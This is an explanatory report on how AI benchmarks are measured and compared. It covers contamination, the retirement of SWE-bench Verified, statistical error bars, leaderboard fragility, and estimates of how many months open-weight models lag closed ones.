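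The adjusted score measures how well a model can do after preparation. This matters to a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own cases. Someone who uses the model as it comes gets the unadjusted performance, and benefits if the vendor has prepared it well for their kind of question.

### Contamination that teaches the task

Contamination is harder to distinguish from training on the test task than the definitions suggest. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3, a small model with public training data, on exact copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves.

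| Benchmark | Before | Copied half | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MuSR (reasoning puzzles) | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |

On MBPP, the model improved mostly on the copied questions, as one would expect from memorisation. On MuSR, it improved just as much on puzzles it had never seen. The copies came with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, so the model may have learned a good way to approach such puzzles. Its score on a related set of detective puzzles didn't improve, but it was scoring near chance on those.

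Vendors try to filter out test questions, but the filters look for matching text, so they can miss equivalent questions that are worded differently. Spiesberger and colleagues found an equivalent of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's training data, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents they found for two coding benchmarks. When they trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on data that included equivalents of half the MuSR puzzles, at about the rate they had estimated for MBPP, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points.

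A rewording test might not detect training on similar material, because such training helps a model with new questions as well as old ones. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one. If a vendor's model improves on only one of them, it was probably trained narrowly for that benchmark. This check also works on closed models.

### The inflated reference score

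When a model has memorised particular questions, its reference score rises more than its score on reworded versions. Three invented models take a four-option test. The first two have equal skill, but the second has memorised the answers to 30% of the original questions and doesn't recognise those questions when they are reworded.

| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
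| Clean | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
| Contaminated, equally skilled | 79% | 64% | 15 points |
| Clean but weak | 40% | 38% | 2 points |

The contaminated model gets all of the memorised 30% right and 70% of the rest, which makes 79%. The clean model's smaller drop is a good sign, because it does equally well on reworded questions and memorisation hasn't inflated its reference score. The weak model's drop is smaller still, but only because its reference score was already low.

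The score on the reworded questions distinguishes the three models here, but memorisation can inflate it too. If the contaminated model still recognised half of its memorised questions after the rewording, it would score 69.4% on them. It would then outscore the clean model in both conditions without being any more skilled.

Contamination, or training on test questions, can inflate benchmark scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a Qwen model, one trained on clean data and the other on a mixture that included six benchmarks three times over. The contaminated copy scored 10.8 points higher on average. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), a small Qwen model's advantage rose sharply when it saw the test questions, then vanished as training continued, though post-training could widen the gap again.

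A large drop, such as Qwen3-235B's 14.6-point drop in the first section, doesn't prove contamination, because a clean model that is sensitive to wording could also fall from 79% to 64%. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* also tested whether the models could fill in missing parts of test questions, and found signs of memorisation on 73.7% of questions for Qwen and 76.6% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's small drop is therefore poor evidence that it was clean. But the 76.6% figure is doubtful, because it rests on partial matches and the model never reproduced a missing part exactly.

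Applying the same change to questions too new for the model to have seen can help separate the two causes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did this with SWE-bench Verified, whose bugs come from well-known public projects. They disguised each project by renaming its files and functions, reordering and rewriting some code, and rephrasing the bug report, but left the bug in place.

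| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

Gemini's drop isn't comparable with the others because Gemini ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. DeepSeek has the smallest drop and the highest score in both conditions, but it isn't necessarily the least contaminated. It took more than twice as many actions per task on the disguised projects, so it may have made up for lost familiarity by searching longer.

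GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of the 110 tasks created after its release, with or without the disguise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder. The evidence for this is thin because the model solved only 19 of the new tasks. If the disguise had reduced its successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, a drop that chance could easily hide. The new names may also be less helpful to anyone. One example changes "QuerySet" to "LedgerSuite", which would puzzle a programmer who had never seen the original.

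New tasks can also contain material that a model saw in training. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models on 580 code repositories created after the models' training data ended, and flagged 68 to 82 repositories per model as probably memorised. The threshold would flag about 29 by chance, and the rest may contain older code copied into new projects.

### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks, and vendors soon quoted it in most model launches. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

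One reason was faulty grading. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for features the description didn't include. These tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

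The other reason was contamination, which adds to the problem of faulty tasks because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter required by the hidden tests, apparently memorized from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, and all three could reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions. OpenAI published examples but not how often each model did this, so nobody can use them to correct the gaps between the three vendors.

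The Decoder pointed out a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. But OpenAI found the first signs of contamination in its own models. Outside OpenAI, human reviewers working with Chen and colleagues also found signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks for each model they tested.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that passes every sound task must pass at least a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%, either because their tests are too lenient or because the model guesses or remembers what the tests require.

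Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also have to report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, the steps taken to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a second score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same rule for vendors' private benchmarks. These are harder to leak, and some analysts use them to measure how far one vendor lags behind another, but outsiders can't inspect them.

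The second score would be the most useful part for comparing vendors, because a lead that disappears on the cleaner tasks may have come from memorisation or faulty tests. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI didn't publish which SWE-bench Pro tasks it judged broken, so other evaluators can't yet calculate that score from its audit.

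## How much of a gap is chance, and what averages hide

A score on only the cleaner part of a benchmark uses fewer questions, so chance affects it more. Even a full benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have written, and another sample would have given each model a slightly different score. The standard error (SE) estimates the typical size of that variation. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score.

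### From one score to a gap between drops

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions that are either right or wrong. For a score s, as a fraction, on n questions:

SE(s) = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model that scores 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. Subtracting one score from another combines their errors. If A and B are one model's scores on the original and reworded questions, C and D are another model's, and all four are independent:

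SE(A − C) = √(SE_A² + SE_C²)

SE((A − B) − (C − D)) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² + SE_C² + SE_D²)

With all four scores near 80%, the errors grow like this:

| Quantity | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 2.8 points | ± 5.6 |
| Gap between two scores | 4.0 points | ± 7.9 |
| Difference between two drops | 5.7 points | ± 11.1 |

A study of this size could find that one vendor's model dropped 10 points more than another's and still not rule out equal drops. Qwen3-235B dropped 11.4 points more than DeepSeek-R1 on reworded questions, but with 198 questions the interval around that gap would have been ± 12 points, wide enough to include zero. Halving an interval takes four times as many questions, so narrowing the one in the last row of the table to ± 3 points would take about 2,700 questions.

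The formula is least reliable on small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 30 out of 30, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model that is right 90% of the time would get a perfect score about once in every 24 runs of the test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals calculated this way are usually much too narrow on small benchmarks.

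### Comparing models question by question

The intervals above are too wide if both models answered the same questions, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores and leaves much of the gap unchanged. A paired comparison takes advantage of this. The evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question and averages the differences. The standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n. Miller also gives an equivalent formula, where r is the correlation between the two models' results:

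SE(A − C) = √(SE_A² + SE_C² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_C)

Suppose one model gets 160 of the 198 questions right and another gets 150, a gap of 5.1 points. The interval around that gap is about ± 8 points if calculated from the totals alone. A paired interval, which compares the models question by question, depends on how many questions only one of them got right.

| Overlap between the models | Only the first is right | Only the second is right | 95% interval for the gap |
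|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right on the same questions | 14 questions | 4 questions | 0.9 to 9.2 points |
| Almost unrelated | 40 questions | 30 questions | −3.2 to 13.3 points |

In the first row, the lead is probably real, but nobody could tell from the two published scores.

The same method works for drops. Each reworded question has an original, so the evaluator can calculate how much each model's result changed on that question and subtract one model's change from the other's. If every pair of the four sets of results had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference between two drops would shrink from ± 11.1 points to ± 7.9.

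Pairing requires results for each question, which outsiders often don't have. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of the gap between two similarly accurate models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models near 80% on GPQA Diamond, that would be 2.8 points, compared with 4.0 without pairing. The rule assumes one answer per question, and Wang tested it only on benchmarks that score correctness.

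### What repeated runs can fix

Miller splits the squared standard error of a score into a part that comes from the questions and a part that comes from run-to-run variation:

SE² = (Q + R / K) / n

Q measures how much the questions vary in difficulty for the model, R is the average variance of its answers to a single question, and K is the number of runs. Extra runs shrink R / K but don't change Q. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second run cuts the squared error by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

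Another of Miller's examples has 198 questions. With paired data and one run per model, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 13.2 points. Ten runs per model lower the gap it can detect at that rate to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6 points.

Repeated runs and pairing work best together. Pairing removes much of the error that comes from the choice of questions, and Wang found that most of what remains is usually run-to-run noise, which averaging repeated runs can reduce. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a typical gap has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant without either method, 8 points with either one alone, and 2 to 4 points with both.

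Setting the temperature to zero isn't a good substitute for repeated runs. A model that would have been right 60% of the time on a question may always be right, and one that would have been right 40% of the time may always be wrong. This removes the variation between runs (R) but raises the variation between questions (Q), which triples in one of Miller's examples. On CRUXEval, a coding benchmark, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, though the proportions of R and Q differed.

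The choice of questions matters only to someone who wants to generalise beyond them. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) treats accuracy on a fixed set of questions as a separate measure. NIST, the US standards agency that published the paper, reports that the paper's statistical models often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. The paper used results from 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks.

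### How unstable single runs are

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each on three maths benchmarks, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. One of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has 30 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is probably a range, because random answering on 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Either way, a small lead in a single run is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

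Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested several models that other researchers had made by training a small DeepSeek model to reason better. On AIME 2024, the improvements were within the chance variation in the original model's scores. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ranked eight models on 105 maths problems. They tested the models in English and Spanish, with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, and ran each of the four combinations three times. Ten of the 12 single-run rankings had at least one pair of models in the opposite order from the ranking based on all three runs.

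Ten out of 12 sounds worse than it is, because a ranking of eight models counts as unstable even if only one of its 28 pairs is in the wrong order. The same models differed significantly from the top scorer, Grok-4, whether the study used one run or three. The study found that a second run removed about 83% of the reversals, but the three-run ranking it used as the truth included those same two runs, so some of the agreement was automatic. The reversals are a good reason to ignore the exact order of closely matched models, but they give little reason to distrust large gaps.

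### Questions that are not independent

Rewording studies often use many versions of each question, which makes the test look larger than it is. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with a small Qwen model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of a school maths problem from one template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded how much the score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 templates and one version of each, and 9.2 points with ten templates and ten versions of each. In the second case, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

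The textbook correction multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. With ten versions per template, the multiplier is about 7.7, so the 100 problems carried about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

The problem also affects ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that correcting for this tripled the standard error. Such corrections work less well when there are few groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates, and there were only ten, the intervals still contained the true score only 85% of the time.

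### Whether the leader wins on most tasks

A lead can be too large for chance to explain and still depend on a handful of tasks. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) checks for this on ten public leaderboards from several fields of AI. It compares every pair among up to 20 of the top models on each leaderboard, and applies three tests to the model with the better average in each pair. The table shows the results for two language model leaderboards, HELM's version of MMLU (57 subjects) and LiveBench (21 tasks).

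| Test | The lead fails if | HELM MMLU | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | The average lead is no more than 0.2 standard deviations of the leads on individual tasks | 23% | 22% |
| Win rate | The leader wins on 60% of tasks or fewer | 34% | 39% |
| Breakdown point | Removing 20% of tasks or fewer could erase the lead | 35% | 36% |
| Any of the three | | 39% | 44% |

On each of the ten leaderboards, between 39% and 75% of model pairs failed at least one test, with the highest rate in time-series forecasting. These pairs come from leaderboards, not from published claims. But on HELM MMLU the failure rate was highest among the top ten models, where vendors are most likely to claim a lead.

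A lead can fail a test and still be real. A model that is much better at law and slightly worse at everything else may really have the higher average. The 20% of tasks in the breakdown test are the ones most favourable to the leader. Oh objects to calling such a model the best without qualification.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Two models that both score 80% may give the same answer to every question, or different answers to as many as 40% of them. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions) and a 448-question version of GPQA. Models with similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the MMLU-Pro questions. The high figures come from weaker models, whose answers can differ more because they get more questions wrong. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

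Yang and Wang attribute the disagreement to systematic differences between the models, because the prompts were the same and the answers were not randomly sampled. Some of it may still be noise, because when two answers are almost equally likely, a model gives the same one every time under those settings, but a trivial change might have led it to give the other. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found evidence of this in two versions of Meta's Llama 3. With one non-random answer per question, the answers to 329 questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse between versions. A quarter of those questions showed no reliable change when Cacioli used ten random samples per question.

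The remaining differences can affect research that uses a model as a tool. Yang and Wang simulated a medical study in which an AI annotator reads patient records and marks side effects. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the study's scale. Two annotators with almost equal accuracy, 93.6% and 93.8%, led to estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, because one missed more side effects among treated patients and the other missed more among untreated ones. A third annotator was 85% accurate but made its mistakes at random, and it led to an estimate of 0.62, which was closer to the true effect than either of the others.

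Eight language models graded pupils' essays from a real trial of a literacy programme. Every model's grades showed that the programme helped, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the original human grades. A researcher who repeats a study with another vendor's equally accurate model can therefore get a different effect size even when what is being studied hasn't changed.

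A small change in a vendor's average can hide the same kind of disagreement. Cacioli compared Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with ten answers to each question. The newer model's average was 2.8 points higher, but it did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. It scored lower in law and higher in physics, economics and psychology. Llama 3.1, by contrast, did worse than Llama 3 in physics. These were all small models. A lawyer or physicist would have learned little from the averages about which one to choose.

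### Leads that come from a few subjects

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY for how well an average represents a model's performance across a benchmark. They divide the questions into k groups and measure the model's accuracy aᵢ in each. If wᵢ is a group's share of the questions and μ is the overall accuracy, the group gets the weight

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

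Groups far from the average get little weight. The weights add up to 1, and b sets how quickly they shrink, based on the typical spread between groups. HARMONY is the entropy of the weights, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H = −(1 / log k) × Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

It reaches 1 when all the groups have equal weight. Here are four invented models, each tested on four subjects with equal numbers of questions:

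| Accuracy by subject | Average | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 83%, 81%, 79%, 77% | 80% | 0.93 |
| 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% | 80% | 0.93 |
| 98%, 74%, 74%, 74% | 80% | 0.79 |

On average, the last model would score 1 point higher than a rival with 79% in every subject, but it would score 5 points lower in three out of four subjects. HARMONY flags that model, but it gives the two middle models the same value because b adjusts to the spread between subjects, which is five times as large in one as in the other. A reader comparing two vendors' models also needs the scores for each subject.

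Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 open-weight models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then made the benchmarks more balanced by removing questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, which has high HARMONY, but changed substantially on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with low HARMONY. However, they removed more questions from benchmarks with lower HARMONY, which may explain part of the difference.

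Performance was less even in larger Qwen and Llama models than in smaller ones, but more even in larger Gemma and OLMo models. Replacing a small model with a large one could therefore make an average more representative for one family and less so for another. The questions were also grouped separately for each model, according to which ones produced similar predictions. An evaluator comparing vendors should use one fixed grouping for all the models, which also makes the method usable on closed models.

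### When a small lead counts

A 2-point lead on one 198-question benchmark could easily be chance, even with paired data. An average lead of 2 points over ten such benchmarks probably isn't, because its interval is about ± 1.8 points if each paired gap has a standard error of 2.8. The evidence is stronger if the same model leads consistently. If two models were equal, one or the other would win all ten benchmarks only about once in 500 tries. But an average lead of 2 points could also come from winning one benchmark by 29 points and losing the other nine by 1 point each, which would be weak evidence about the models in general.

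On real leaderboards, Oh found the same pattern, with a narrow but consistent lead holding up better than a larger one that came from a few tasks. The tasks need to be different enough to provide separate evidence. On HELM MMLU, adding similar subjects didn't help, since the share of fragile leads was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

Paired data and repeated measurements can also make a small lead on a single benchmark convincing. Wang compared two versions of a model at several points during training on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Without pairing, the difference was indistinguishable from noise. With pairing, it was 1.7 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Combining pairing with averaging each task's results over five consecutive points in training raised that to 3.5.

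The usual 5% significance threshold is too lenient for comparing many models. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and about two would differ significantly by chance. A lead that passes a stricter test may still have a cause other than ability. For example, infrastructure that suits one model better could raise that model's scores on all ten benchmarks.

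## Turning score gaps into months of lag

When one group of models leads another on many benchmarks, people often express the lead as time. They disagree most about how far open-weight models, many of the best of them Chinese, trail the leading closed models from American vendors. Estimates from 2026 range from about one to ten months. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in a gap of six to twelve months.

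For most of these estimates, the evaluator combines each model's results into a single number, then converts the difference between two models' numbers into months.

### How a capability index works

A capability index can't be a plain average of a model's scores, because few models take all the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. They use this formula:

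score = expit(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope controls how quickly scores rise with ability and is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks. Software adjusts these numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

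Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. Models that took several tests fill the holes by linking those tests together. Here is an invented example in which both slopes are 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 50% | not tested | 0 |
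| **Q** | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| **R** | not tested | 73% | 4 |

Q's score on the easy test gives it an ability of 2. Q scored 27% on the hard test, which gives that test a difficulty of 3. R's 73% then gives it an ability of 4. P and R have no test in common, but the index puts R 4 units ahead. The comparison depends entirely on Q. If Q had scored 35% on the hard test, R's ability would come out at 3.6. Real indices have many linking models, so an error in any one of them matters less.

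The units of ability are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which predict WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of the same work and now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. When Epoch AI launched the index, it set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150.

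The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler version, the Rasch model, which gives each question its own difficulty but no slope. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance.

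Both versions assume that one number can describe a model, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it can't. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. An index with more coding tests would therefore favour Claude models. The formula also works less well on new benchmarks where nearly every model scores close to the floor, and Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

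### From points to months

The frontier is the highest score that any model has reached by a given date. If it rises steadily, the conversion is a division:

lag in months = gap in points / points the frontier gains per month

A gap of 8 points is four months of lag if the frontier gains 2 points a month, and eight months if it gains 1. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated Anthropic's pace separately in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

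| Pace | Points per year | Lag for an 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 16.0 months |
| Frontier since September 2024 | 14 | 6.9 months |
| Anthropic's models up to July 2026 | 18 | 5.3 months |
| The same, including Claude Mythos Preview | 25 | 3.8 months |

A lag measured this way can shrink because the leader sped up, even if the trailing model is still just as many points behind. The pace of improvement can also depend on which vendor is leading. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models started improving faster in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025.

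The same problem arises with other scales. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a human. From METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. Together, these figures imply that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time were four months, scaling01's figure for software engineering, the same ratio would mean a lag of 3.2 months.

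Most evaluators measure lag by looking back to the date when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score, rather than by dividing the gap by a pace. Lags measured this way can jump because the frontier moves in steps. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 raised the ECI record from 169 to 174 on 9 November 2026. This put every open-weight model 5 points further behind, but their lags didn't change, because closed models had reached their scores on the same dates as before. An open-weight model that scored 169 would be matched to GPT-6 Astra, from early September. One that scored 170 would be matched to Fable 5.2, which would make its lag about two months shorter.

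A small error in a score can therefore change the estimated lag by months. For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scored 154.2, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 158.2. Kimi's interval alone allows a lag of three to seven months.

The lag also depends on how ties are counted. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had been an average of 8 points and four months behind since January. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. Much of the difference comes from Epoch AI's rule that an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. Kimi was at least six months behind by late May if it had to score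 higher to catch up, but if those scores count as a tie, the lag starts from a later closed model. Epoch AI says that requiring a strictly higher score would raise its average lag to six months.

### The estimates side by side

CAISI based its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, giving the five areas equal weight. The estimate compares American models with Chinese ones, while most of the other estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later Chinese model, from the vendor also known as Zhipu, and doesn't include an abstract-reasoning test.

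Another analysis from 2026 uses individual benchmark scores instead of an index. It sets thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses a threshold to when the first open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The analysis includes about 110 such lags. Some benchmarks lacked results for important models, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged which crossings to trust, and the analysts overruled it in some cases.

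Two groups looked at cybersecurity alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise results from a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Raschka (2026) gives the newest general estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index.

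| Estimate | Models | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | ECI | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five areas | 8 |
| Threshold analysis, 2026 | Best open-weight models | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| Threshold analysis, 2026 | Best open-weight models | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | ECI | 4, or 6 with the strict rule |
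| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open-weight models | Task length | 4.4 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Progress Index | 6 |

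Some of these lags are measured at the open-weight model's release, while others are averages over a period or apply to a later date. Raschka gives two lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Claude Fable 5.1: 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights, and 93 days on 3 December. Neither model's score had changed between those dates, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

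Raschka's figures for Kimi and Ergo also show why a model's nationality and the availability of its weights are separate questions. Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, is about three months further behind than Kimi.

### The choice of tests

Kimi K3 gives a good view of how much the tests matter, because several people estimated its lag within days of its launch.

| Test or index | Kimi K3's position |
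|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | Ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| ECI (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath | Still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old |

The Arena result comes from Axios and the rest from scaling01. The ranges for the two indices come from the nearest closed models above and below Kimi. When scaling01 fitted trend lines instead, the lag rose to 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 on the ECI, so the lag depended more on the index than on the method.

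According to scaling01, agents and short coding tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability. Moonshot's own announcement had a similar bias, since 24 of its 35 benchmarks tested vision or agents and none covered cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi significantly below the newest closed models in cybersecurity.

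Estimates disagree on whether open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for cybersecurity, but CAISI estimates a shorter one for GLM-5.2. AISI's results for the same model also differed between tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has fewer of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

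*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, April 2026) gives a reason to expect longer lags on newer kinds of work. Leading American labs pay enormous sums for training tasks and data, and their followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. Coding data is also widely available, while data for law, accounting or healthcare is more often private. If Lambert is right, an index of established tests will understate the lag on work that leading labs have just started to train for.

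### Public and private tests

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI put the same model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's individual scores explain most of the disagreement, and the last row of this table is calculated from those scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
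|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private; rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private; visual puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no score |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public; hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Average of the other six, all public | 91.8% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 84.8% |

On the six benchmarks in the last row, DeepSeek's model is slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, which supports DeepSeek's claim. On the other three, it trails Opus by 14 to 17 points. CAISI's weighting makes these three count for more than a third of the result. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract-reasoning test, so it has as much weight as all the mathematics tests combined.

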